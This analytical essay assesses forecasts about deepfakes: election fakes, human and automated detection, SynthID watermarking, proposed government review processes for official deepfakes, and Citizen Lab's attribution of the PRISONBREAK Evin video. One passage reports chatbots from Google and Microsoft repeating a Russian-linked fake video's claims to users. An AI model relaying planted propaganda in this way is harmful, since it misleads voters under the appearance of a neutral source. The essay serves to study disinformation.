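Most of the deepfakes seem to have failed. According to an EEAS report, average viewers could easily tell that the AI videos from Storm-1516 and Overload were fake, and few real people engaged with them. The same report calls AI impersonations "increasingly sophisticated and credible". These findings seem to conflict, probably because the best fakes were improving while most operators kept making crude ones.

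The broadest review of election fakes, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case that WIRED magazine had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They asked whether the maker had meant to deceive, and how much it would have cost to produce something similar without AI.

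Thirty-nine of the 78 cases involved no deceptive intent. Some were parodies, and others were chatbots' wrong answers to voters' questions. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning, they apparently only wanted better campaign material. One California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, so only 35 cases were attempts at political deception.

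Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that none of the deceptive fakes would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to imitate with actors, voice impersonators or photo editing. One of the videos WIRED had counted as AI actually used a hired actor. Kapoor and Narayanan also cited the News Literacy Project, which found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. In 2024, somebody made a cheapfake much like the drunken Pelosi clip by slowing down a recording of Kamala Harris until she seemed to slur her words.

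The cost estimate is less convincing than the rest of the review. A few hundred dollars is trivial for a presidential campaign, but the magician's fake Biden cost $1, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to make hundreds of fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that making misinformation was never the hard part. Someone still has to get it in front of people, and those most willing to believe it usually agree with its message already. More fakes would then compete for the same partisan audience, and voters on the other side would be no easier to persuade. This argument explains why a crude edit can do as well as a polished deepfake. It applies best to countries with close, polarized contests, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, and is little guide to places where one side controls most of the media.

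Brennen and colleagues, of New York University, replied that it was too early to declare that misinformation isn't an AI problem. They had tried to build a comprehensive archive of AI in political communication but collected only 71 examples. Political consultants sent in very few, perhaps because voters dislike AI. Meta and Google label some political ads as digitally created, but the data researchers can download omits the label, so the team had to scroll through the ads looking for a small gray line of text. A Purdue University group that also collected posts by ordinary users had just under 500 examples, going back to 2017. Brennen and colleagues concluded that with so little data, nobody could say how much AI had affected the election.

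A lack of documented effects doesn't prove a lack of harm, and a deceptive ad in a county race could easily have gone unnoticed. But a deepfake that swung the presidential election probably would have been noticed, given how many reporters and researchers were looking for one. PolitiFact noted that the Biden robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief, didn't depend on AI.

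A few fakes did have visible effects. On 22 May 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon caused a brief dip in the US stock market, according to CSIS. But the fourth general prediction was only that deepfakes would often fail and rarely prove decisive, and that is what happened.

The 2026 elections suggest that a weak fake can also gain influence through chatbots. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its claims to users, as Jessica Brandt explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument assumes that a propagandist has to find an audience. Here, people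 asked a chatbot a question and got the propagandist's answer from an apparently neutral source. It is unknown whether this cost Talarico any votes.

The Talarico video was part of a wider effort. Bond (2026) reported in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* that Kremlin-backed groups were returning to tactics they had used in earlier elections. American law offers little protection against them. According to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), most state laws on political deepfakes only require political actors to disclose their use of AI, which a covert foreign operation won't do.

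### Doubting real recordings

The fifth general prediction, that people would come to distrust genuine recordings, has plenty of examples. CSIS reported in 2024 that both sides in the Israel-Hamas war had frequently dismissed genuine material as fake. It also cited research finding that Russia's AI deceptions had made Ukrainians significantly more skeptical of everything they saw online. That finding is plausible, but Ukrainians have also had years of ordinary Russian disinformation, and it must be difficult to separate the effects of the two.

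Politicians have exploited the doubt, as the liar's dividend predicts. Iyer described Indian politicians who called an embarrassing video a deepfake although the evidence suggested it was real. The prediction has therefore come true, but like the prediction of frequent failure, it was a safe one in January 2023.

Byman and colleagues also worried that soldiers might delay or ignore a genuine order because they feared it was a deepfake. There is no well-known public case of this. Armies have other ways to confirm an order, and an army that lost a position because its soldiers doubted a real order would have good reason not to disclose it.

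The 2026 war with Iran provided a clearer example of public doubt than anything in the previous three years. AI-generated pictures appeared to show the body of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, under rubble, and 62 fake accounts linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards helped spread them. Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East, a research organization, recounted that when Netanyahu then appeared at a press conference, online commentators claimed the footage was itself a deepfake. Zelenskyy had successfully countered the deepfake of his surrender in 2022 with a genuine video, but genuine footage of Netanyahu failed to convince at least some of the people who had heard he was dead.

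The problem is spreading beyond war and politics. Microsoft (2026) warned that as real and synthetic content become harder to tell apart, people can become both easier to manipulate and less confident in legitimate sources. It advised organizations to verify messages explicitly instead of trusting them by default.

### Can people or machines spot a fake?

People can't reliably tell real media from fakes by looking and listening. CSIS tested nearly 1,300 North Americans aged 18 to 85 on a mix of real media and fakes made with publicly available tools. On average, they were right 51.2% of the time, about the same as guessing.

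| Type of media | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Images | 49% |
| Silent video | 51% |
| Audio | 54% |
| Video with sound | 55% |

Participants did worse when the speaker used a language they weren't fluent in, which matters for propaganda aimed at foreign audiences. Only 10.7% recognized the most convincing image as AI-generated. The most convincing video with sound fooled 75.8%, even though it used older technology and had been on YouTube since April 2022.

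These results are bleak, but they don't show that people doubt everything. If half the items were real, somebody who trusted every one would also score 50%. The test also removed the context people normally rely on, which can expose a fake even when nobody spots a flaw in the picture. Fact-checkers exposed the fake Pakistani general by finding the original press conference, and the sobbing Ukrainian conscript was too young to have been drafted. As CSIS pointed out, many lower-quality fakes still contain obvious glitches, which is probably why viewers could recognize Storm-1516's videos.

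The Brookings prediction was mainly about automated detection. Byman and colleagues expected deepfake makers to train their generators against each new detector until it no longer caught the fakes, as malware authors do with antivirus software. They thought some detection methods worked well in 2023, but that detection was unlikely to work in the long term.

Sixteen months later, two of the four authors sounded more hopeful. In May 2024, Byman and Subrahmanian, writing with the legal scholar Daniel Linna, called detection techniques still "in their infancy" but said they were improving "by leaps and bounds" and would get better in the coming years. Both forecasts could be right if detectors improve for a while and then fall behind. But each forecast also suited the argument it accompanied. The four authors wanted governments in 2023 to invest in authenticating genuine messages, which is more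 urgent if detection will eventually fail. The 2024 paper warned democracies that a government's deepfake would usually be exposed, perhaps years later by better AI, and that requires detection to succeed.

Exposing a fake years later doesn't help in a war, where speed matters most. Yadav's article for ORF Middle East lists five cases from the first weeks of the 2026 Iran war and how long it took for someone to first debunk or identify each one.

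| Case | What exposed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Fake satellite image of a US base | Google's SynthID watermark and visual analysis | About 2–3 days |
| AI video of an attack on the Burj Khalifa in Dubai | Automated detectors | About 2 days |
| Old footage from Yemen, presented as a strike on a US base in Saudi Arabia | Matching buildings to satellite images | About 3 days |
| Coordinated campaign of AI videos | Analysis of the accounts' behavior | Within a week |
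| Pictures of Netanyahu's body | SynthID and another detector | About 1–2 days |

One detector gave the Burj Khalifa video a 99.9% probability of being AI-generated, so detection was still feasible. But it came late, and fakes in this war had reached millions of viewers before anyone exposed them. The only cheapfake in the table, the footage from Yemen, took as long to debunk as any of the individual AI fakes, which suggests that much of the delay was the time people took to notice a post and check it. Five cases are far too few to be sure, and they include only cases that someone solved. A high score on a known fake also doesn't show how often a detector flags real footage as fake.

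SynthID works differently from the detectors that Byman and colleagues expected to fail. It is a hidden signal that Google's AI tools add to what they generate. Google's checker looks for that signal rather than for mistakes in the picture, so better image quality doesn't defeat it. But the checker can only identify material from tools that add the signal, and a state with its own generator has no reason to add it. A missing signal therefore doesn't show whether the material is real.

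The prediction about detection is graded "too vague to score" because it has no deadline. The Brookings paper's practical advice was better than its forecast. It recommended that governments rely on verification codes, separate sources and records of where a recording came from, which still work when a fake looks perfect.

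## Have democratic governments used deepfakes, and did any adopt the proposed rules?

Verification codes help governments targeted by deepfakes. Byman and colleagues also wanted rules for governments tempted to make deepfakes, based on a model from computer security.

### A review borrowed from computer security

US agencies sometimes find a software flaw that neither the maker nor the public knows about. An agency can keep the flaw secret and use it to hack an adversary, or report it to the maker, which can then fix it for everyone. The government decides which to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the competing interests of its departments. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favors disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

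In a May 2023 Lawfare article, Byman and colleagues explained the steps with an imaginary flaw in Microsoft Word. The FBI finds it and notifies a secretariat, typically run by the National Security Agency (NSA), which has one business day to alert its contacts at ten agencies. Any of them can claim an interest in exploiting the flaw. If the agencies disagree, a review board of the same agencies tries to reach a consensus and, failing that, takes a majority vote. A losing agency can appeal to the National Security Council.

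Suppose the NSA wants to use the flaw in Microsoft Office against an Iranian drone facility. The Pentagon also runs Office, and some of its officials fear that Iran would discover the attack and copy it. The board might then decide to tell Microsoft about the flaw. If the target were the Revolutionary Guards' internal network and an attack seemed imminent, the board might keep the flaw secret.

Under the Deepfakes Equities Process, any US agency that wanted to use a deepfake would have to submit it to a similar review. The Justice Department would check the law, the Treasury might consider financial markets, and Commerce would consider how social media companies would react. Someone would also be assigned to consider Americans who might see the fake. In the authors' example, the US military proposes a fake video of Putin bragging about how easily he fools his own people, to be released before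 the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. One agency would rather wait until the war has begun. Another objects that the fake would later discredit genuine footage of Russian atrocities.

The authors named several differences between the two processes. An agency creates a deepfake rather than discovering it, as it would a software flaw. Microsoft welcomes bug reports, but a social media company that unknowingly hosts a government's deepfake will want to remove it. Retaliation is easier with deepfakes because individuals can make them too. A deepfake can also harm the United States if Americans believe it or stop trusting their government once they learn who made it. Doing nothing is therefore a safer default than it is with software, since rejecting a deepfake leaves no flaw unrepaired.

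The original report also proposed an international code of conduct, perhaps under the United Nations. Byman and colleagues cited the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime as an imperfect precedent. They thought that even states already using deepfakes might accept limits on fakes that could disrupt industry or health care. They advised democracies not to answer deepfake propaganda with their own, because "fighting fire with fire will burn democratic societies far more". They said democracies should not use deepfakes to divide allies, undermine popular support or polarize societies. They urged caution about intelligence operations too, but were more open to military ones. They imagined a deepfake of a Russian general ordering his troops out of a besieged Ukrainian city so that aid could get in.

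### Five scenarios and seven questions

In March 2024, Byman and Subrahmanian, two of the four Brookings authors, developed the proposal with Daniel Linna in *Government Use of Deepfakes*, a paper for CSIS. They put five hypothetical cases to six people: a retired US general, a retired US intelligence chief, a retired general from Asia, a former White House lawyer, a technology executive and a disinformation specialist at a European think tank.

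In three of the cases, a government wants to discredit a foreign leader. One leader has apparently stolen an election, another is planning a genocide, and the third is about to invade a neighbor and is preparing deepfakes of his own as a pretext. The other two cases are commercial. In one, criminals have crashed a company's shares with a deepfake, and a government considers faking a statement by a critic of the company to calm the stock market. In the other, a drug company fills its own computers with flawed copies of its designs to mislead anyone who steals them.

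All but one of the interviewees liked the fake drug designs, which only a thief would use. They all rejected the stock market plan, because a government shouldn't help a private company spread lies. They also agreed that a government must never aim deepfakes at its own population.

The interviewees disagreed about whether governments should answer deepfakes with deepfakes. According to Byman and his co-authors, the executive wanted a "no-first-use policy" but thought that a government attacked with deepfakes could flood the internet with its own. A non-US military leader also thought retaliation might be acceptable. The former White House lawyer preferred to expose Russian fakes quickly and disrupt the people spreading them. In the Lawfare podcast *How Should Governments Use Deepfakes?* (Lostri, Byman and colleagues, 2024), Subrahmanian said that one interviewee opposed deepfakes under almost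 any circumstances.

The 2024 paper treated retaliation more favorably than the 2023 report did, listing tit-for-tat use among the purposes that interviewees largely accepted. Two months later, in Lawfare, Byman and colleagues described a milder form of retaliation in which a democracy answers a dictatorship's deepfakes with clearly labeled ones to teach the public how easy deepfakes are to make.

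The authors drew seven questions about any proposed deepfake from the interviews: whether it will work, who will see it, whom it could harm, whether it is legal, whom it depicts, what it is for, and whether anyone could trace it. A "deepfake equities commission" run by the White House would consider the answers. Its members would come from the Pentagon, the State, Justice and Treasury Departments, and the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, and it might include a civil society representative with a security clearance. The commission would presume that deepfakes should not be used, and the president would have to approve any exception.

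The interviewees also disagreed about who should approve a deepfake. A retired US military leader thought that any deepfake of a national leader needed the president's consent, but the former White House lawyer said the CIA could decide alone if the president had already authorized the wider covert operation. The authors took the stricter view but made a large exception, letting the president delegate the decision to the secretary of defense or another senior official during an ongoing conflict. They probably needed the exception because a White House committee is unlikely to suit officials with a day or two to complete a mission. Subrahmanian said on the podcast that these officials worried him most.

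### The case for military use

The 2023 report said that democracies would "almost certainly consider" making deepfakes, and evidence of that came quickly. On 6 March 2023 The Intercept reported that US Special Operations Command was seeking deepfake technology. The CSIS paper attributes this report to leaked documents, but John Tramazzo, an Army lawyer who teaches at the US Naval War College, wrote for West Point's Modern War Institute that the source was a public request for commercial bids. In October 2024 The Intercept reported on another special operations document. These documents are good evidence of interest, but they don't show that anyone used a deepfake.

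The Intercept's article implied that the United States was being hypocritical because it had warned for years about other countries' deepfakes. Tramazzo replied that the law of war permits deception, and that deepfakes could confuse an enemy and protect troops on the move. In some of his examples, the person depicted consents, which avoids the usual objection that deepfakes show people saying things without their permission. A US commander could agree to appear in fakes that place him in several locations at once. A president in Zelenskyy's position could agree in advance to deepfakes that show him still issuing guidance after his death.

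The CSIS paper's account of international law partly supports Tramazzo. The paper distinguishes a ruse, such as a fake order that seems to come from the enemy's own side, from perfidy, which exploits an enemy's trust in legal protection. Luring soldiers into an ambush with a fake invitation to meet the Red Cross would be perfidy, and therefore illegal.

Tramazzo opposed using deepfakes outside armed conflict, because the loss of American credibility would outweigh any benefit. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian thought this loss of credibility was hard to avoid in wartime too. They expected most government deepfakes to be exposed eventually, sometimes because an agency proud of its work had leaked the story. People might then doubt what the same government said about vaccines or a real foreign threat, and an adversary could dismiss any damaging evidence as an American fake.

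The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Brookings report accepted that a government might plant a fake for a single person, such as a video meant only for Putin in which a Russian general voices disloyalty. Tramazzo agreed with the report that officials should weigh the trade-offs carefully. His case is strongest for deceptions that stay on the battlefield, but the best-documented wartime example from a democracy spread beyond it.

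### PRISONBREAK

On 23 June 2025, during Israel's war with Iran, Israeli aircraft bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Soon afterwards, a six-second black-and-white video appeared that seemed to show the explosion at the gate. According to DW, Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, posted it with the words "Viva la libertad, carajo!", and the New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD used it, then deleted it and added disclaimers. The video was almost certainly AI-generated. Among other flaws, the sign above the door was wrong. Hany Farid told CBS News that someone may have made the video with a tool that animates a still image.

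Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced the video to PRISONBREAK, its name for a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly all the accounts were created in 2023 but had published 99.5% of their posts since January 2025. About half were registered with the same obscure email domain. The accounts mostly posted from desktop computers, during office hours in the Middle East.

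The team checked each piece of evidence against three hypotheses about who ran the network. It judged the most likely operator to be an Israeli agency or a contractor working closely with one. It rated the likelihood that the US government ran the network as "medium-high" and the likelihood for any other government as low. The team said it could not attribute the network conclusively.

The main argument is timing. The strikes lasted from about 11:17 to 12:18. One of the accounts mentioned explosions at 11:52, and another posted the video at 12:05, a minute before the first genuine footage that the researchers could find on X. An edited second video followed within an hour of the last strike. This suggests that somebody knew about the attack in advance, but a person without that knowledge might also have made the fake in time. The first bombs had fallen 48 minutes before it appeared, which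 might have been long enough to produce six seconds of grainy footage from an old photograph of the gate with the right tool. Fittarelli and colleagues conceded that professionals could have worked that fast, though they thought it less likely.

They also counted Saar's post as evidence against American responsibility, but it is weak evidence because major news organizations fell for the same clip. The network also promoted an openly pro-Israeli account that posted its own AI video of Evin burning four minutes after the first fake, which is stronger evidence. Israel remains the best guess because no other government fits all the evidence as well.

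According to Dawn, sources told the Israeli newspapers Haaretz and TheMarker that Persian speakers ran fake accounts with AI tools, in a campaign operated from Israel and funded by a private entity with government support. L'Orient Today's *Israel reportedly funded campaign to restore Tehran's monarchy* treats this campaign and PRISONBREAK as one operation, though the sources may have been describing different fake accounts. The Israeli embassy in Washington did not immediately respond when CyberScoop requested comment for *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran*.

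The seventh general prediction, that some democratic governments would "generate and deploy" deepfakes, has partly come true. Saar, a minister in a democratic government, posted a fake, but his post doesn't show that the government made it or that he knew it was fake. If Citizen Lab is right about Israel's role in PRISONBREAK, that operation would fully match the prediction. The Evin clip is AI-made war footage, but the network also shared deepfakes in the narrow sense. In August 2025 it promoted a video that appeared to show three real Iranian singers, all previously imprisoned for supporting protests, performing a well-known protest song with new lyrics calling for revolution. The video had 466 views on YouTube when Citizen Lab checked.

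Evidence from 2026 makes it more certain that Israel has used synthetic media, but it doesn't change the grade. For *Secret Mossad branch revealed*, Ilnai (2026) interviewed the founder of an influence branch that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, set up in 2021. The article reports that the Mossad ran fictitious accounts to destabilize the Iranian government and created online influencers with AI. Invented influencers are deepfakes only in the broad sense. Ilnai also writes that regime change was not a Mossad objective in June 2025, which is somewhat at odds with the PRISONBREAK network's calls for revolt. If the network was Israeli, another agency or a contractor may have run it.

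### The Evin video and the seven questions

Suppose a government did plan the Evin video, and its officials had first taken the idea to a commission like the one in the CSIS paper.

| Question | The Evin video |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | It fooled major news outlets. The posts that followed, urging people to go and free the prisoners, drew almost no response, apart from one with 46,000 views. No crowd came. |
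| Audience | Anyone on X, and soon television viewers and newspaper readers around the world, including Israelis. |
| Harms | The accounts told civilians that a prison bombed minutes earlier was safe to approach. Iranian security forces swarmed it that afternoon. |
| Law | Faking footage of a real strike is probably lawful propaganda. Sending civilians toward the site is harder to square with the duty to take "constant care" to spare them. |
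| Target | A building. No leader appears, which lowers the bar for approval. |
| Goal | An uprising, not protection from an immediate threat. Iranian state media were spreading AI-made war footage too, so officials could have called it tit for tat. |
| Traceability | BBC Persian identified the clip as a fabrication, and within four months Citizen Lab had named Israel as the likely source. |

The best argument for the video is that it showed an event that really happened. One of the retired generals told CSIS that a fake based on the truth could be justified if real footage was hard to get and the aim was to prevent something worse. But real footage of Evin was available almost at once. The Carnegie Endowment describes a video of the smoke, filmed from a nearby apartment, that reached the human rights group WITNESS the same day. The fake therefore gained perhaps a minute over real footage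 and provided a more dramatic picture. But it also gave people a reason to doubt real evidence of a strike that killed 80 people, according to the Iranian authorities. L'Orient Today reports that the wider campaign also reinforced the Iranian government's claim that foreigners manipulate its protesters.

A commission that started from a presumption against deepfakes should have refused this one, mainly because the audience was large and the posts were dangerous to anyone who obeyed them. But under the Brookings paper's wartime exception, the decision might have fallen to a defense minister whose own forces were carrying out the strike.

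The efficacy question also covers whether an honest method would work as well, and the Mossad had already found one that did. Ilnai reports that in November 2022 the Mossad leaked a genuine photograph it had held since 2011, showing an Iranian minister embracing a woman who was not his wife and wore no hijab. The minister resigned within days.

### Did anyone adopt the rules?

In May 2024, Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian were still writing that there "should be" an interagency group to review deepfakes, and they mentioned no government that had one. Since then, the US has issued a national security memorandum on AI (in October 2024), Congress has passed further defense authorization acts, and the UN has continued to discuss military AI. It is unclear whether any of these led to a review process or a code of conduct for governments' own deepfakes.

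A government could also have a classified process for reviewing deepfakes. Outsiders know about the Vulnerabilities Equities Process mostly from the document released in 2017, and a government would have similar reasons to keep a deepfake review secret. But a secret review would only partly satisfy the CSIS paper's proposal, which called for the procedure to be public, even if individual operations stayed classified, so that citizens would know what limits their government had accepted.

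Ilnai asked the founder of the Mossad's influence branch whether Israel might turn the branch's tools on friendly countries or on Israelis. The founder said he understood the worry but that this was a matter of "basic responsibility", as with any other Mossad capability. He said the branch had a mandate only for Iran and Lebanon and would need at least a year to prepare for anywhere else. He didn't mention any outside review.
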